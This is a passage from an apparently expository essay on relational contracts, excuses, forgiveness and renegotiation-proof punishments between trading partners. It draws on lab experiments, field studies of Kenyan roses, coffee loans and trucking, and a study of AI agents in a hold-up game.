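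Players were more willing to accept an excuse the first time than when a partner repeated it. At the higher return, they cooperated after 52% of excuses from a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, but after only 16% from a partner who had used the same excuse in that round. Admitting a defection drew less cooperation than denying it. Even when the partner had cooperated in the previous round, players cooperated after only 29% of admissions.

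At the higher return, messages raised cooperation from 33% to 44% of choices. At the lower return, cooperation fell from 25% to 21% with messages, a difference that may be due to chance. Players at the lower return who usually opened by cheating and claiming otherwise earned 0.43 points a round, against 0.24 for everyone else. At the higher return, those who usually opened with honest cooperation earned 0.95, against 0.85 for the others.

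Arechar and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which players saw their partner's true intention. Most players responded to the intention and ignored the actual move. This helped cooperation even at the lower return, where unverified messages had not helped. An agent with an honest excuse should therefore include evidence, such as the bank's notice of an outage.

### When the party at fault does not know

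In the Harvard and Nottingham experiments, players knew when their own choices had misfired. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2019, also covers the case in which they don't know. Its 206 players at New York University played a game that had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. In some sessions, both players saw a signal of each player's choice, and each signal had a 10% chance of being wrong. In others, each player saw only the signal of the partner's choice, and so didn't know when the signal of their own choice was wrong. A third group saw their partners' choices without error.

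Earnings depended on the signal, so a player lost money when a partner's cooperation registered as a defection. A buyer loses money in the same way when a parcel goes missing in transit.

Cooperation is hard to explain when each player sees only its own signal of what the other did. A player who expects the partner to cooperate should dismiss a bad signal as an error, because punishing it would only start a quarrel. But if players dismiss every bad signal, they can gain by cheating. Theorists have found equilibria that avoid this problem, but these require players to randomise in complicated ways.

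In their last four relationships, the players still cooperated in 46% of rounds with private signals, 58% with shared signals and 46% without errors. The gap between private and shared signals could be due to chance. Lenient rules made up about half of all rules with either kind of signal, compared with a third without errors. The working paper also reports that players forgave less with private signals than with shared ones, but the estimated shares of forgiving rules (45% and 53%) are too close to establish this. The abstract of the published version, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019), omits this claim.

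When signals were private, about 20% of players used a running tally, the most common cooperative rule. The score starts at 0, rises by 1 after each good signal, falls by 1 after each bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates whenever the score is 0 or higher. The player therefore retaliates immediately if a new partner's first signal is bad, but after two good signals would still cooperate following two bad ones.

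### Past cooperation and the theoretical conditions

In *Determinants of Relational Contract Performance* (Wu, 2020), buyers and sellers had more to decide than whether to cooperate. Each round, a buyer proposed a quality level from 1 to 15, a fixed payment and a bonus. The seller accepted or refused, then chose the quality, and the buyer decided whether to pay the bonus. Both sides saw the true quality, so there was no noise. The 110 participants had either an 80% or a 50% chance of another round with the same partner.

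Wu checked every offer against conditions like those in Levin's model. Sellers refused 23% of the offers that met these conditions and 50% of the rest. Sellers who accepted delivered less than the agreed quality in 45% of the contracts that met the conditions and 72% of those that did not.

A history of cooperation predicted acceptance about as well as the conditions did, and it predicted delivery better. If both sides had honoured a deal in the previous round, the chance of under-delivery was 37 to 69 percentage points lower, depending on the statistical model. Meeting the conditions lowered it by 7 or 8 points when the chance of another round was 80%. Some of the difference associated with history is presumably selection, because two people who have just kept a deal probably tend to keep deals. The estimate fell from 69 points to about 37 once Wu allowed for lasting differences between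 sellers.

The buyers may also have found the conditions hard to work out. When the chance of another round was 50%, only 13 of 542 offers met the conditions, although suitable contracts existed. Under Wu's formula, the bonus in those rounds had to fall within a range less than four points wide. When the chance was 80%, the range was about 19 points wide at the most efficient quality. Software could calculate this range instantly, so agents might depend less on history than these buyers did.

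### From laboratory players to firms and software

The stakes in all these games were small. At Harvard, cheating gained a player 2 points, or about seven cents. Players there also decided quickly, taking 1.3 seconds on average. Results varied between groups of players. Arechar and colleagues note that a repeat of the Harvard experiment at Caltech gave nearly the same results, but at a return of 2 without messages, their Nottingham players cooperated in 33% of choices, compared with 49% at Harvard.

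Wu defends the use of students by arguing that the experiments test a general theory, and that it is the theory that carries over to other settings. This argument is less convincing when past cooperation, which the basic model leaves out, predicts delivery better than the theory's own conditions do.

Some experiments have studied groups, whose decisions are closer to how firms decide. Psychologists have generally found groups more competitive than individuals in games of this kind. But in *Individual versus Group Choices of Repeated Game Strategies*, Cason and Mui had groups and individuals choose rules from a list for a game with errors, and the groups chose tit-for-tat and forgiving rules more often. Always defecting was still the most popular choice for both. In games without errors, Cooper and Kagel found that two-person teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals. They also found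 that the rules teams discussed differed from those inferred statistically from their choices, because teams improvised. The percentages in the table above may therefore describe players' actions better than their intentions.

One finding supports applying the results to firms. After the game, Fudenberg and colleagues had the Harvard players divide money with a stranger, and those who gave more had been no more lenient in the game. The players seem to have been lenient to earn more rather than out of kindness, and a profit-seeking firm would have the same reason to be lenient.

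However, software may be better than people at exploiting leniency. If a buyer's agent retaliates only after two breaches in a row, a supplier in the weekly trade can cheat every second week unpunished and earn an average of 4 instead of 3. In the Harvard games, defecting first and then playing a lenient rule would have earned 0.2% to 5% more than the best cooperative rule at the three higher returns, but hardly anyone did this. An agent built to maximise profit might well find such a plan. The running tally has the same weakness once a partner has built up credit, unless each failure removes more credit than a success adds.

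## Punishments that both sides would not agree to cancel

An agent could threaten a harsher punishment to try to prevent any cheating, but after a breach, two agents that can talk to each other may agree to cancel the punishment instead of carrying it out.

Suppose the buyer and the supplier in the weekly trade have adopted grim trigger, and the supplier cheats. At a δ of 0.9, ending trade costs each side 18. The supplier's agent proposes a fresh start, which would make each side 2 a week better off. If the buyer's agent accepts, the supplier has gained 2 by cheating and lost nothing. A supplier that expects this has no reason to fear the threat.

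Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, see an inconsistency in relying on threats to end cooperation forever. Two traders who believe they can cooperate won't stop for good because one of them once cheated, even if they agreed beforehand that they would.

The threat can fail even if a fresh start is far from certain. Suppose the two sides have a chance r of agreeing to restart before each week of stopped trade. Grim trigger then deters cheating only if δ(1 − r) ≥ 1/2, so at a δ of 0.9 it fails once r exceeds 44%. The two-week suspension, which also costs the injured side as much as the offender, fails once r exceeds 31%.

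### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

A plan for a repeated game specifies what both sides will do after every possible history. A continuation is what the plan prescribes from some point onwards. Grim trigger has two continuations, permanent trade and permanent withholding, and both sides prefer permanent trade.

Farrell and Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if neither side could ever gain by departing from it alone, and if none of its continuations is strictly better for both sides than another. Grim trigger does not meet the second condition. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently developed the same idea and also published it in 1989.

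Some poor plans pass the weak test. If both agents cheat every week whatever happens, the plan has only one continuation, so the agents have nothing better within it to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore add a strong version, in which no continuation may be worse for both sides than some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan. Permanent cheating fails this test if another plan that passes the weak test would earn each agent 3.

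Ignoring past breaches because the past is over would rule out every punishment, and with it all cooperation that depends on punishment. Farrell and Maskin take a middle position, in which history may decide which of several continuations the two sides follow, provided that they would not both prefer another. A workable punishment must therefore leave the injured side at least as well off as a fresh start would.

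### A week of penance

The prisoner's dilemma has a punishment that the two sides would not both agree to cancel. For one week after a breach, the offender performs and the injured side does not. If the supplier cheated, it ships a batch that the buyer does not pay for. Penance here means a loss that the offender bears, to the injured side's benefit, before normal trade resumes.

The buyer earns 5 in the penance week. A fresh start would give it only 3, so it has no reason to waive the penance.

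The supplier earns 0 in that week. If it refuses, it earns 1, because both sides withhold, but it still owes the penance a week later. Refusing therefore gains it 1 now and delays the return to normal trade, worth 3, by a week. It accepts if

3δ ≥ 1, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

Penance deters cheating when δ is at least 2/3, as tit-for-tat does, because the offender again loses 3 the week after gaining 2.

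The buyer must also stop withholding payment after one week. If it withholds payment again, it commits a new breach and owes penance itself. The same condition that deters the supplier from cheating also deters the buyer from this breach.

Two contrite tit-for-tat agents would make these same moves after a breach that both can see. Researchers developed the idea of contrition while studying mistakes, and the idea of penance while studying renegotiation.

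Lengthening the penance helps only up to a point. At a δ of 0.6, one week lowers a cheating supplier's payoff by 1.8, which is too little to deter it. Two weeks lower it by 2.88, which is enough, and 3δ² is 1.08, just high enough for the supplier to accept the penance. With three weeks, 3δ³ is only 0.65, so the supplier does better to keep refusing, and an agent that demands this much may get no amends at all.

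The one-week plan also passes the strong test. The two sides together earn 5 in the penance week instead of 6, but as long as neither can pay the other, no other way of trading would make both better off at that point. Van Damme (1986) showed more generally, in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, that sufficiently patient players can still reach any outcome that gives each more than permanent cheating would, even if they can renegotiate, using punishments that always benefit the punisher.

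These punishments are harder to arrange in other kinds of trade. Farrell and Maskin's general condition is that each side must have a punishment that holds the offender below its normal earnings, even if it resists, while the other side earns at least as much as usual. Two sellers who compete on price can hardly meet this condition, because the offender can undercut any price that gives the injured seller a profit and take most of that profit. A seller with a small share of the market would earn more by undercutting this way than it normally does. In Farrell and Maskin's example, two sellers competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least about 32% of it. If they compete by choosing quantities instead, the minimum is one-ninth.

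### Paying instead of stopping

The penance week reduces joint earnings by one unit because the buyer does not make its payment, which is worth more to the supplier than it costs the buyer. If the supplier can instead pay the buyer a sum F while both keep performing, joint earnings do not fall.

A payment made the week after the breach deters cheating if δF ≥ 2. At a δ of 0.9, F must be at least about 2.2. If the alternative to paying is the end of the relationship, the supplier will pay as long as F is no more than the future trade it would lose:

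F ≤ 2/(1 − δ), which is 20.

Any payment between 2.2 and 20 works. The range narrows as δ falls, to between 3.3 and 5 at a δ of 0.6 and to exactly 4 at a δ of 1/2. Payments can therefore deter cheating at every δ where grim trigger can, without stopping the trade.

The table compares the responses at a δ of 0.9. It counts gains and losses from the response alone, discounted to the week of the breach.

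| Response | Offender | Injured side | Lowest δ that deters | Would both cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | −18 | −18 | 0.50 | yes |
| Two-week suspension | −3.42 | −3.42 | 0.62 | yes |
| One-week penance | −2.7 | +1.8 | 0.67 | only in return for a payment |
| Payment of 3 | −2.7 | +2.7 | 0.67 | no |

Amends also lose little surplus when breaches are accidents. Suppose an apparent breach occurs in 5% of weeks, as in the earlier example, and both agents can see who failed. Averaged over the two sides, one-week penance then keeps 19.8 of the possible surplus of 20, and payments keep all of it. The two-week suspension kept 18.4.

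Levin's model of relational contracts uses the same device. When both sides can see performance, they never have to end a good relationship to punish a breach, because they can keep trading on terms that leave the offender no better off than it would be outside it. Goldlücke and Kranz (2013), in *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts*, study repeated games in which the players act and then transfer money in every period. They give simple conditions for finding the best outcomes the players can sustain at any discount factor δ, and extend these conditions to outcomes that survive renegotiation.

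An agent that lacks the cash, or whose principal has capped its spending, can pay in instalments. If the supplier can pay no more than 1 a week, two instalments cost it 1.71 at a δ of 0.9, which is too little to deter a breach, but three cost it 2.44, which is enough. The supplier has reason to keep paying because each instalment is less than the 2 a week it gains from the trade. A supplier with no cash can still do the penance of shipping a free batch.

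Bargaining is a bigger difficulty, because the ability to settle can weaken deterrence even though each settlement makes both sides better off. Suppose the plan calls for a week of penance, but the supplier offers money to skip it. The buyer earns 5 during the penance and 3 in normal trade, so it would accept anything above 2. The supplier would pay up to 3. If the supplier negotiates well enough to pay just 2, the breach costs it only 1.8 at a δ of 0.9, and cheating is profitable again. Even splitting the gains from settling equally can be too lenient. At a δ of 0.75, the penance would cost the supplier 2.25 and deter it, but a payment of 2.5 would cost it only 1.88. A principal could guard against this by forbidding its agent to settle for less than a set sum, provided the other side believes the instruction will stand.

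The two sides could also agree that anyone who proposes to cancel a punishment owes penance. The injured side would then gain by refusing the proposal and reporting it. This would make even some wasteful punishments hard to cancel, but only if the two sides don't also agree to ignore this rule.

### When the two cannot agree on who breached

An agent can be required to make amends only if it is known to be at fault. Suppose a batch arrives damaged, and neither agent can tell whether the supplier packed it badly or the buyer's warehouse dropped it. They could stop trading without deciding who was at fault, but both would agree to cancel that punishment. They could toss a coin to decide who makes amends, but a cheat would then be equally likely to lose 3 or gain 2, an average loss of only 0.5. A third party that can establish who failed, like the arbitrator in Boyd and Mathew's model, would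 help more here than a harsher penalty.

The problem is worse if only the buyer can see the damage, because paying the buyer F for every bad batch then rewards false reports. Having the supplier pay a charity instead would remove this temptation, but the penalty would no longer be renegotiation-proof, because both sides would gain by agreeing to split the money between themselves. This tradeoff is one reason to spend money on delivery scans and inspections that both agents can read.

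Punishment by other traders may be harder to cancel through renegotiation. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, study markets in which many partners punish a player who cheats one of them. If everyone can see what everyone does, the possibility of renegotiation does not weaken this enforcement. The same holds with private information if one party deals with many others who can talk among themselves and only pairs can renegotiate.

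### What people do when they can talk after a breach

The theory predicts that a chance to talk after a breach will undermine threats that hurt both sides. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested this on 346 students at Case Western Reserve University. The students played firms setting prices, so "cooperation" means keeping prices high.

Each pair played two periods and then split up. In the first period, players earned 60 points each if both set high prices and 15 each if both set low prices. A player who undercut a high price with a medium one earned 114, and the other lost 24. In the second period, players earned 120 each if both set high prices, 90 if both set medium prices and 30 if both set low prices. A pair could deter undercutting, which gained a player 54 points, by threatening to set low prices in the second period, which would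 reduce each player's earnings by 90. But once someone had cheated, both would still earn more by setting high prices. If they could talk at that point, the theory predicts no cooperation in the first period.

After ten rounds without communication, only 4% of players chose the high price in the first period. For the next ten rounds, some groups could chat before the first period. Their cooperation jumped, then declined, then recovered, and 72% chose the high price in the last round. Other groups could also chat between the two periods. They cooperated more, and their cooperation did not decline.

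Players renegotiated much as the theory predicts. After one player had cheated, someone proposed high prices for the second period in 89% of the conversations, and 64% of those pairs then set them. Cheated players chose the high price in the second period 65% of the time, compared with 45% when they could not talk after the breach. Punishment was so weak that cheating was profitable on average, by 35 points a round in the fifth and sixth rounds with chat.

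Cooper and Kühn attribute the high cooperation to the players' other messages. Of the players who had been cheated, 73% told the other player off, often rudely. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Fear of such messages may have kept most players honest, but the evidence is indirect. The 56 players who were never told off cheated on 2% of their agreements, but players were told off for cheating, so this group would contain few cheats even if fear had no effect. The other 20 cheated on 49% of their agreements, and being told off did not reform them.

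Experiments with simpler messages also support this explanation. In a follow-up experiment, players could communicate only by choosing from a menu of proposed prices, once before the first period and again between the two periods. The second chance to send a message did not change cooperation. Cooper and Kühn also cite a similar experiment by Andersson and Wengström, in which renegotiation through a limited set of messages reduced cooperation.

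The earlier chat also reduced cheating, particularly when players threatened a punishment harsh enough to make cheating unprofitable. Among players who could talk only beforehand, an explicit threat to set low prices lowered the recipient's chance of cheating by about 26 percentage points. Players with a menu could make the same threat, but 90% of their threats named the medium price, which was too mild to deter cheating.

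Renegotiation can also strengthen people's sense of obligation. In *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, Krupka, Leider and Jiang ran a trust game in which most players made promises and largely kept them, even at a cost. Successful renegotiation made players more trustworthy. Many players did not try to renegotiate, although they had nothing to lose by asking.

Neither mechanism necessarily works for AI agents. A rude message doesn't punish an AI agent unless its developers have trained it to respond to rudeness or its principal reads the message. Agents that exchange only proposals may behave more like the players with menus, in which case amends would need to leave the offender worse off.

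### An option that AI agents could renegotiate

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, an experiment by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), directly compares AI agents with people on the hold-up problem. In this problem, a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine to one buyer's needs. Adapting the machine raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but it is worth nothing to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000, and the seller will accept because the alternative is nothing. A seller who foresees this does not adapt the machine, and the two lose a joint gain of $4,000.

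An option can solve the problem. Suppose the contract lets the buyer see whether the seller has adapted the machine before deciding whether to buy it for $15,000, and bars a sale on any other terms. The buyer will pay $15,000 for an adapted machine worth $22,000 but not for an unadapted one worth $10,000. The seller therefore adapts it and keeps $7,000.

Like grim trigger, this contract relies on threats that both sides would like to cancel. If the seller has not adapted the machine, a unit worth $10,000 to the buyer goes unsold, although both would gain from a sale at a lower price. If the seller has adapted it and the buyer lets the option lapse, the two of them lose $22,000. When they can renegotiate, the buyer declines the option in either case and offers a price close to zero, so the seller earns nothing by adapting the machine.

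People did not behave this way in a laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, published in 2011. Yao and colleagues had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play a game with the same structure, each instructed to maximise its side's profit. The table shows how often the seller adapted the product.

| Contract | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None: the buyer names a price afterwards | 41.5% | 0% |
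| Fixed price of $15,000, adapted or not | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at $15,000, no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at $15,000, renegotiation allowed | 67.2% | 0% |

Each figure for the agents comes from 288 games, covering 96 business scenarios and three model pairings. Hoppe and Schmitz think the renegotiable option helped people because its price shaped what each side felt entitled to. The price did not have this effect on the agents. Yao and colleagues also tried naming $15,000 as a non-binding reference price, and again no seller adapted. One seller explained that "the buyer gains more by declining the option and offering about 0".

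That seller was right about the buyers. No seller had adapted a machine without a binding option, so Yao and colleagues asked buyer agents separately what they would offer for an adapted one. None offered more than $1,000.

Two further tests suggest that the agents were not simply reciting a textbook answer or following the instruction to maximise profit too literally. In the first, removing the instruction changed no seller's decision to adapt. In the second, the option price was below the value of the unadapted machine, so the buyer would buy it anyway and adapting only added cost. All 48 sellers who faced this choice declined to adapt, whereas an agent that had merely learned that options protect investment would have adapted.

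The comparison with people is less exact because Hoppe and Schmitz used a different setting, with real money and human partners. The result is clear for these two models, but a firm may find it hard to act on, because the option protects the seller only if the parties cannot renegotiate it, and courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid renegotiation.

Each game was also played only once, so the buyer had no future trade to lose. The ContractSim experiments, in which AI agents perform a supply contract, do not fill this gap, because they leave out renegotiation. In principle, repetition could replace the option. Suppose the seller can adapt a new machine every month, and the buyer promises to pay $10,000 for each. The buyer then earns $12,000 a month, compared with $10,000 if it gets unadapted machines for almost nothing. If it broke the promise, it would gain $10,000 once and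 lose $2,000 in every later month, so it keeps the promise if δ is at least 5/6. At a promised price of $8,000, which just covers the seller's cost, a δ of 2/3 is enough. The buyer would break a promise to pay $15,000 at any δ, because it would earn only $7,000 a month by keeping it.

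## How firms treat failing partners: Kenyan roses, coffee loans and American trucking

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the gain from cheating and the value of future trade. A firm's accounts usually show neither, because the firm did not cheat and the future trade has not happened yet. Kenya's rose exporters are an exception because they trade alongside an open auction, where prices show what an exporter could have earned by breaking its agreements.

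### How an auction price measures temptation

Kenyan growers can send roses to the Dutch auctions, which inspect the flowers and enforce payment, or sell them directly to a foreign buyer, usually a wholesaler. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, studied the direct sales, which have almost no legal backing. Only 32 of the 74 producers they surveyed had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts covered volumes, quality and delivery dates.

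Direct buyers mostly pay the same price all year, while auction prices vary by season. Macchiavello and Morjaria note in their 2023 review that the auction price around Valentine's Day is about 40% higher than in an average week.

Suppose an exporter has promised a buyer 100,000 roses at 11 cents each, and the auction price rises to 15 cents. The exporter can gain €4,000 by sending the roses to the auction instead. The buyer can gain €11,000 by taking the roses and refusing to pay. Both keep the agreement if

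- δ × (the exporter's future gain from continuing) ≥ €4,000, and
- δ × (the buyer's future gain from continuing) ≥ €11,000.

Adding the two gives €15,000, which is what the roses would fetch at auction. The agreed price cancels out, as the bonus did in Malcomson's version of the inequality, so a researcher needs only the number of roses and the auction price to calculate the relationship's minimum value. *The value of international business relationships*, a plain-language account of the study in Microeconomic Insights, summarizes the idea as "a relationship is only as valuable as the largest temptation it can resist," though strictly the relationship could be worth more.

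Macchiavello and Morjaria had customs records of all Kenyan rose exports over four years. For each relationship, they picked the week in which the roses would have fetched the most at auction, which was the week of Valentine's Day for about 40% of relationships. In the 2006–07 season, the average relationship had to be worth at least 3.8 times its average weekly revenue to outweigh the two sides' combined temptation to break the deal. The buyer's temptation was usually the larger part.

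This minimum is conservative because it assumes that a cheat gets away with only one week's roses and that cheating would end the relationship. If the injured side might forgive, a cheat risks only part of the relationship's value, so the relationship must be worth even more to keep both sides honest.

The minimum equals the relationship's actual value if the two sides already trade as much as the relationship can support. In that case, an unexpected 10% rise in the auction price should lead them to trade about 10% fewer roses in the peak week, which keeps the temptation the same. Macchiavello and Morjaria estimated a fall of 9.4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 17%. Relationships were no more likely to end in weeks when auction prices were high. These firms seem to have handled temptation mostly in advance, by limiting how much they entrusted to each other. A trading agent could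 do the same by capping its orders, which would leave it fewer breaches to respond to.

Relationships also became more valuable with experience. When the same pair had made 10% more shipments, its relationship was worth about 6% more. Levin's basic model does not predict this, because the best terms in it never change. Macchiavello and Morjaria therefore suggest that buyers were learning whether their exporters were reliable.

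### Which buyers the exporters kept supplying

After a disputed presidential election in December 2007, ethnic violence broke out in parts of Kenya. Forty-two of the 74 surveyed producers were in the affected regions. These producers were missing half of their workers on average, compared with 1% elsewhere, and could replace very few of them. None of the 74 had expected the violence. Exporters in the affected regions could not meet all their commitments and had to choose which buyers to disappoint.

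The main sample covers 189 relationships between 56 exporters and 71 foreign buyers, each with at least 20 shipments in the 20 weeks before the violence. In the affected regions, deliveries to direct buyers fell by about 16% during the week of the violence, while sales to the auctions fell by about half. The auctions were then paying more than most direct buyers, so exporters gave up money to protect their relationships.

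Exporters could also influence how much they had to sell, for example by hiring guards or setting up camps for threatened workers. Among the 42 affected firms, the share of workers lost was about 40 percentage points higher at firms that sold only at auction than at those that sold only to direct buyers, after adjusting for location and the make-up of the workforce. Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2021), in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry*, also found smaller losses of workers and output among firms with direct contracts, and among larger firms. Exporters did not cause the violence, but how hard they worked to deliver despite it depended partly on what the buyer was worth to them, so there is no sharp line between being unable and being unwilling to perform.

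Exporters did not protect all direct buyers equally. Macchiavello and Morjaria compared buyers of the same exporter and found that deliveries were most reliable in relationships of medium age. Reliability rose with the number of past shipments up to about 500 and then declined. About a quarter of the relationships in the affected regions were past that peak. In the rest of Kenya, a relationship's age made no difference to reliability.

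Their explanation is that exporters were protecting a reputation for reliability. Suppose a buyer starts with even odds that an exporter is reliable. A reliable exporter never misses a delivery in normal times, and an unreliable one misses 5% of them. After n deliveries in a row, the chance that the exporter is reliable is

1/(1 + 0.95ⁿ),

which is 63% after ten deliveries and 99.4% after a hundred. Suppose also that, during the violence, a reliable exporter that tries hard fails 10% of the time and an unreliable one 14.5%. A failure then lowers the buyer's confidence from 63% to 54% in the younger relationship, but only from 99.4% to 99.1% in the older one. The exporter can therefore let down an old buyer at little cost. A very new buyer also gets less, because that relationship is not yet worth much.

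Buyers in more valuable relationships tended to get better deliveries. If the relationships had worked mainly as insurance, the most valuable ones should have given the exporter the most slack. But the decline after 500 shipments suggests that a buyer can hurt itself by trusting a supplier too much. An agent that never revises its opinion of an old supplier may be supplied last when goods are scarce.

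Most buyers stayed with their exporters. In the affected regions, 16 of the 94 relationships (17%) ended before the next season, compared with 8 of the 95 (8%) elsewhere. Exporters that had delivered more during the violence were more likely to keep their buyers. Buyers therefore seem to have considered how well an exporter coped, even though everyone knew about the violence. But the evidence is thin, because only 24 relationships ended in total.

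### Coffee mills that could deliver but did not

The rose exporters had a good excuse, but coffee mills sometimes break their agreements without one. *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (Blouin and Macchiavello, 2019) estimates how often this happens, using a lender's records of 967 loans to 272 mills in 24 countries.

Before the harvest, a mill signs a contract to deliver coffee to a foreign buyer months later. A lender lends the mill money against the contract, and the mill uses it to buy coffee cherries from farmers. When the coffee arrives, the buyer repays the lender directly. The mills are fairly large, with average sales of $3.7 million a year, but courts and arbitrators can do almost nothing to make them deliver.

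Some contracts fix the price in advance. Under others, called differential contracts, the buyer pays the world price at delivery plus or minus an agreed amount. Suppose a mill has promised 100,000 pounds of coffee at a fixed $1.50 a pound, and the world price at delivery is $1.95. The mill can gain $45,000 by selling to someone else. Under a differential contract it would gain almost nothing, because the contract price would have risen too.

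Blouin and Macchiavello measured the price surprise in each contract by dividing the world price at delivery by the price the futures market had predicted when the two sides signed. In this example, the ratio is 1.3 if the market had predicted $1.50. The lender's files did not record whether the coffee arrived, so the main measure of default is whether the loan was at least 90 days late or never repaid.

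A higher world price might also make a mill unable to deliver, because farmers would charge more for their cherries. To rule this out, Blouin and Macchiavello looked at deliveries due after the harvest, when the mills had already paid the farmers. A price rise at that point can only make a mill better off. They compared deliveries due in the two weeks before the price jumped by at least 3% in a week with those due in the two weeks after.

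| | Fixed price | Differential price |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts in default | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Effect of a price 10% higher than expected | +3.0 points | no clear effect |
| Effect of a price jump after the harvest | +14.3 points | no clear effect |

The post-harvest estimate for fixed prices comes from only 123 contracts, but the increase is similar with a one-week window (about 12 points) and a three-week window (about 10 points).

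From these results, Blouin and Macchiavello conclude that between 42% and 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic. The upper figure comes from comparing default rates, which were 14.5% when the price was higher than expected and 6.8% otherwise. The difference of 7.7 points is 59% of the overall rate of 13%. The true share is probably lower, because some mills that defaulted when the price was unexpectedly high may have been in real difficulty because cherries cost more. The lower figure comes from the post-harvest comparison.

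So even where courts were nearly useless and cheating was sometimes very profitable, about half of the defaults had other causes. An agent that always assumes cheating, or always assumes an accident, would often be wrong. It can often make a better judgment by working out what its partner stood to gain from defaulting. A mill that fails to deliver just after a price jump deserves more suspicion than one that fails when prices are falling.

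### What happened to the mills that defaulted

The lender's later decisions are consistent with this. After a default on a fixed-price contract, a mill was about 7.5 percentage points less likely to get another loan. The drop was larger when the default followed an unexpected price rise, and differential contracts showed no such pattern.

It is unclear how much of this was punishment. A mill might default because it no longer needs the lender, so the end of the relationship would cause the default rather than result from it. Blouin and Macchiavello tried to separate the two explanations by using price surprises to predict defaults. The estimated effect grew to 53 points, which suggests that lenders or buyers did cut off mills that cheated, but the margin of error is wide and only just excludes zero. The lender may also have revised its opinion of the mill without meaning to punish it, but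 the deterrent is the same because the mill loses the loan either way.

Nearly all the defaulting mills were still in business years later, though they no longer borrowed from this lender. This supports the view that many of them could have honoured their contracts. It also shows that mills could survive losing a lender and perhaps a buyer, because others would still trade with them.

In about 13% of cases, the mill itself or a different buyer repaid the loan, usually on time. Loan officers said that this often meant the mill had broken its contract with the original buyer. The lender then tried to recover the money in other ways, including finding the mill a new buyer. The lender could therefore be repaid in full even when the breach mainly hurt the original buyer.

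Buyers often renegotiated. Several described suppliers who asked for a better price after the market had risen, and one said, "I would say the majority of the time we accept it." That buyer explained that enforcing the contract was almost impossible and that giving up the supplier was "not always a good choice". Buyers still saw such a request as a clear sign that a supplier was unreliable. A supplier that got its higher price might receive fewer orders the next year, although the interviews do not show how often this happened.

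Firms can also avoid the problem by choosing a differential contract, which removes most of the temptation to default but leaves the mill exposed to falling prices. Pairs with more valuable relationships could risk fixed prices. Strategic default therefore occurs mainly in relatively good relationships, since firms in weaker ones protect themselves with differential contracts. Using a model of this choice, Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that the median mill valued its relationships at 44% of the contract's value, and that it would produce about 20% more if contracts were perfectly enforceable.

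The buyers did not default when prices fell, even though they could have bought cheaper coffee elsewhere. They had typically hedged their purchases in the futures market, so cancelling a delivery would have left them exposed on another contract that a court would enforce. A principal could similarly give its agent commitments that make a breach expensive.

### Demotion instead of dismissal

Carriers in American trucking face a similar temptation. Their contracts with shippers (the firms with goods to move) typically fix the price of a load but let the carrier turn it down. When spot prices rise, the carrier can reject the load and earn more from someone else. Macchiavello and Morjaria report that Harris and Nguyen, using very detailed data, found that shippers deterred rejections by threatening to end the relationship, and that carriers cooperated more when future business was potentially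 worth more to them.

Shippers commonly rank several carriers for a route and offer each load to the next on the list if the first refuses, so they can move an unreliable carrier down the list instead of dropping it completely. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein has described American manufacturers that do something similar, scoring their suppliers and reducing orders step by step.

The weekly trade shows how small such a reduction can be. Suppose the buyer permanently withdraws a share f of the supplier's orders after a breach, and that the gains from trading and from cheating both shrink in proportion. The supplier gained 2 by cheating and now loses 2f a week, so cheating does not pay if

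2 ≤ 2f × δ/(1 − δ), that is, when f ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At a δ of 0.9, withdrawing 11% of orders is enough. The share rises to a third at a δ of 0.75 and two thirds at 0.6. At 0.5, the buyer must withdraw all orders, which is grim trigger. After a second breach, the buyer can withdraw the same share of the remaining orders, because the supplier's gain from cheating has shrunk too.

Demotion preserves much more trade than dismissal. With accidents in 5% of weeks, as before, cutting orders by 11% after each accident would leave the average supplier with about 75% of its original orders after a year, compared with 7% under grim trigger. Losing a quarter of its orders is still a large loss for a supplier that never cheated, so the buyer should restore orders after a period of good performance. For instance, it could halve orders for three weeks, which is also enough to deter cheating at a δ of 0.9.

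If the buyer can move the withdrawn orders to another supplier on equally good terms, it loses nothing by cutting them, so it has no reason to restore them just because the first supplier promises to do better. But it needs a second supplier that is ready to step in, and keeping one can be expensive.

Long-term relationships also hurt firms outside them. In later work on trucking, Harris and Nguyen found that these relationships had large benefits over spot deals, but that each one took loads and trucks out of the spot market and made it work less well. The existing mix of relationships and spot deals achieved 44% of the gains that an ideal arrangement between a shipper and a carrier would have produced.

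### How much failure to tolerate

A buyer that scores a supplier's performance must decide which score is bad enough to end the relationship. *Forgiveness in Vertical Relationships* combines a formal model of this decision with interviews with 30 managers at eight large companies in the Netherlands.

One company rated suppliers on quality, delivery, cost, responsiveness and innovation, and combined the ratings into a green, yellow or red light. It told suppliers it expected green, but it ended the relationship only if they got a red. Another company graded suppliers from A to D and dropped only those with a D. Both showed suppliers their scores on each item, so suppliers could see that their performance was falling before they lost the business, and could object to errors in the buyer's records.

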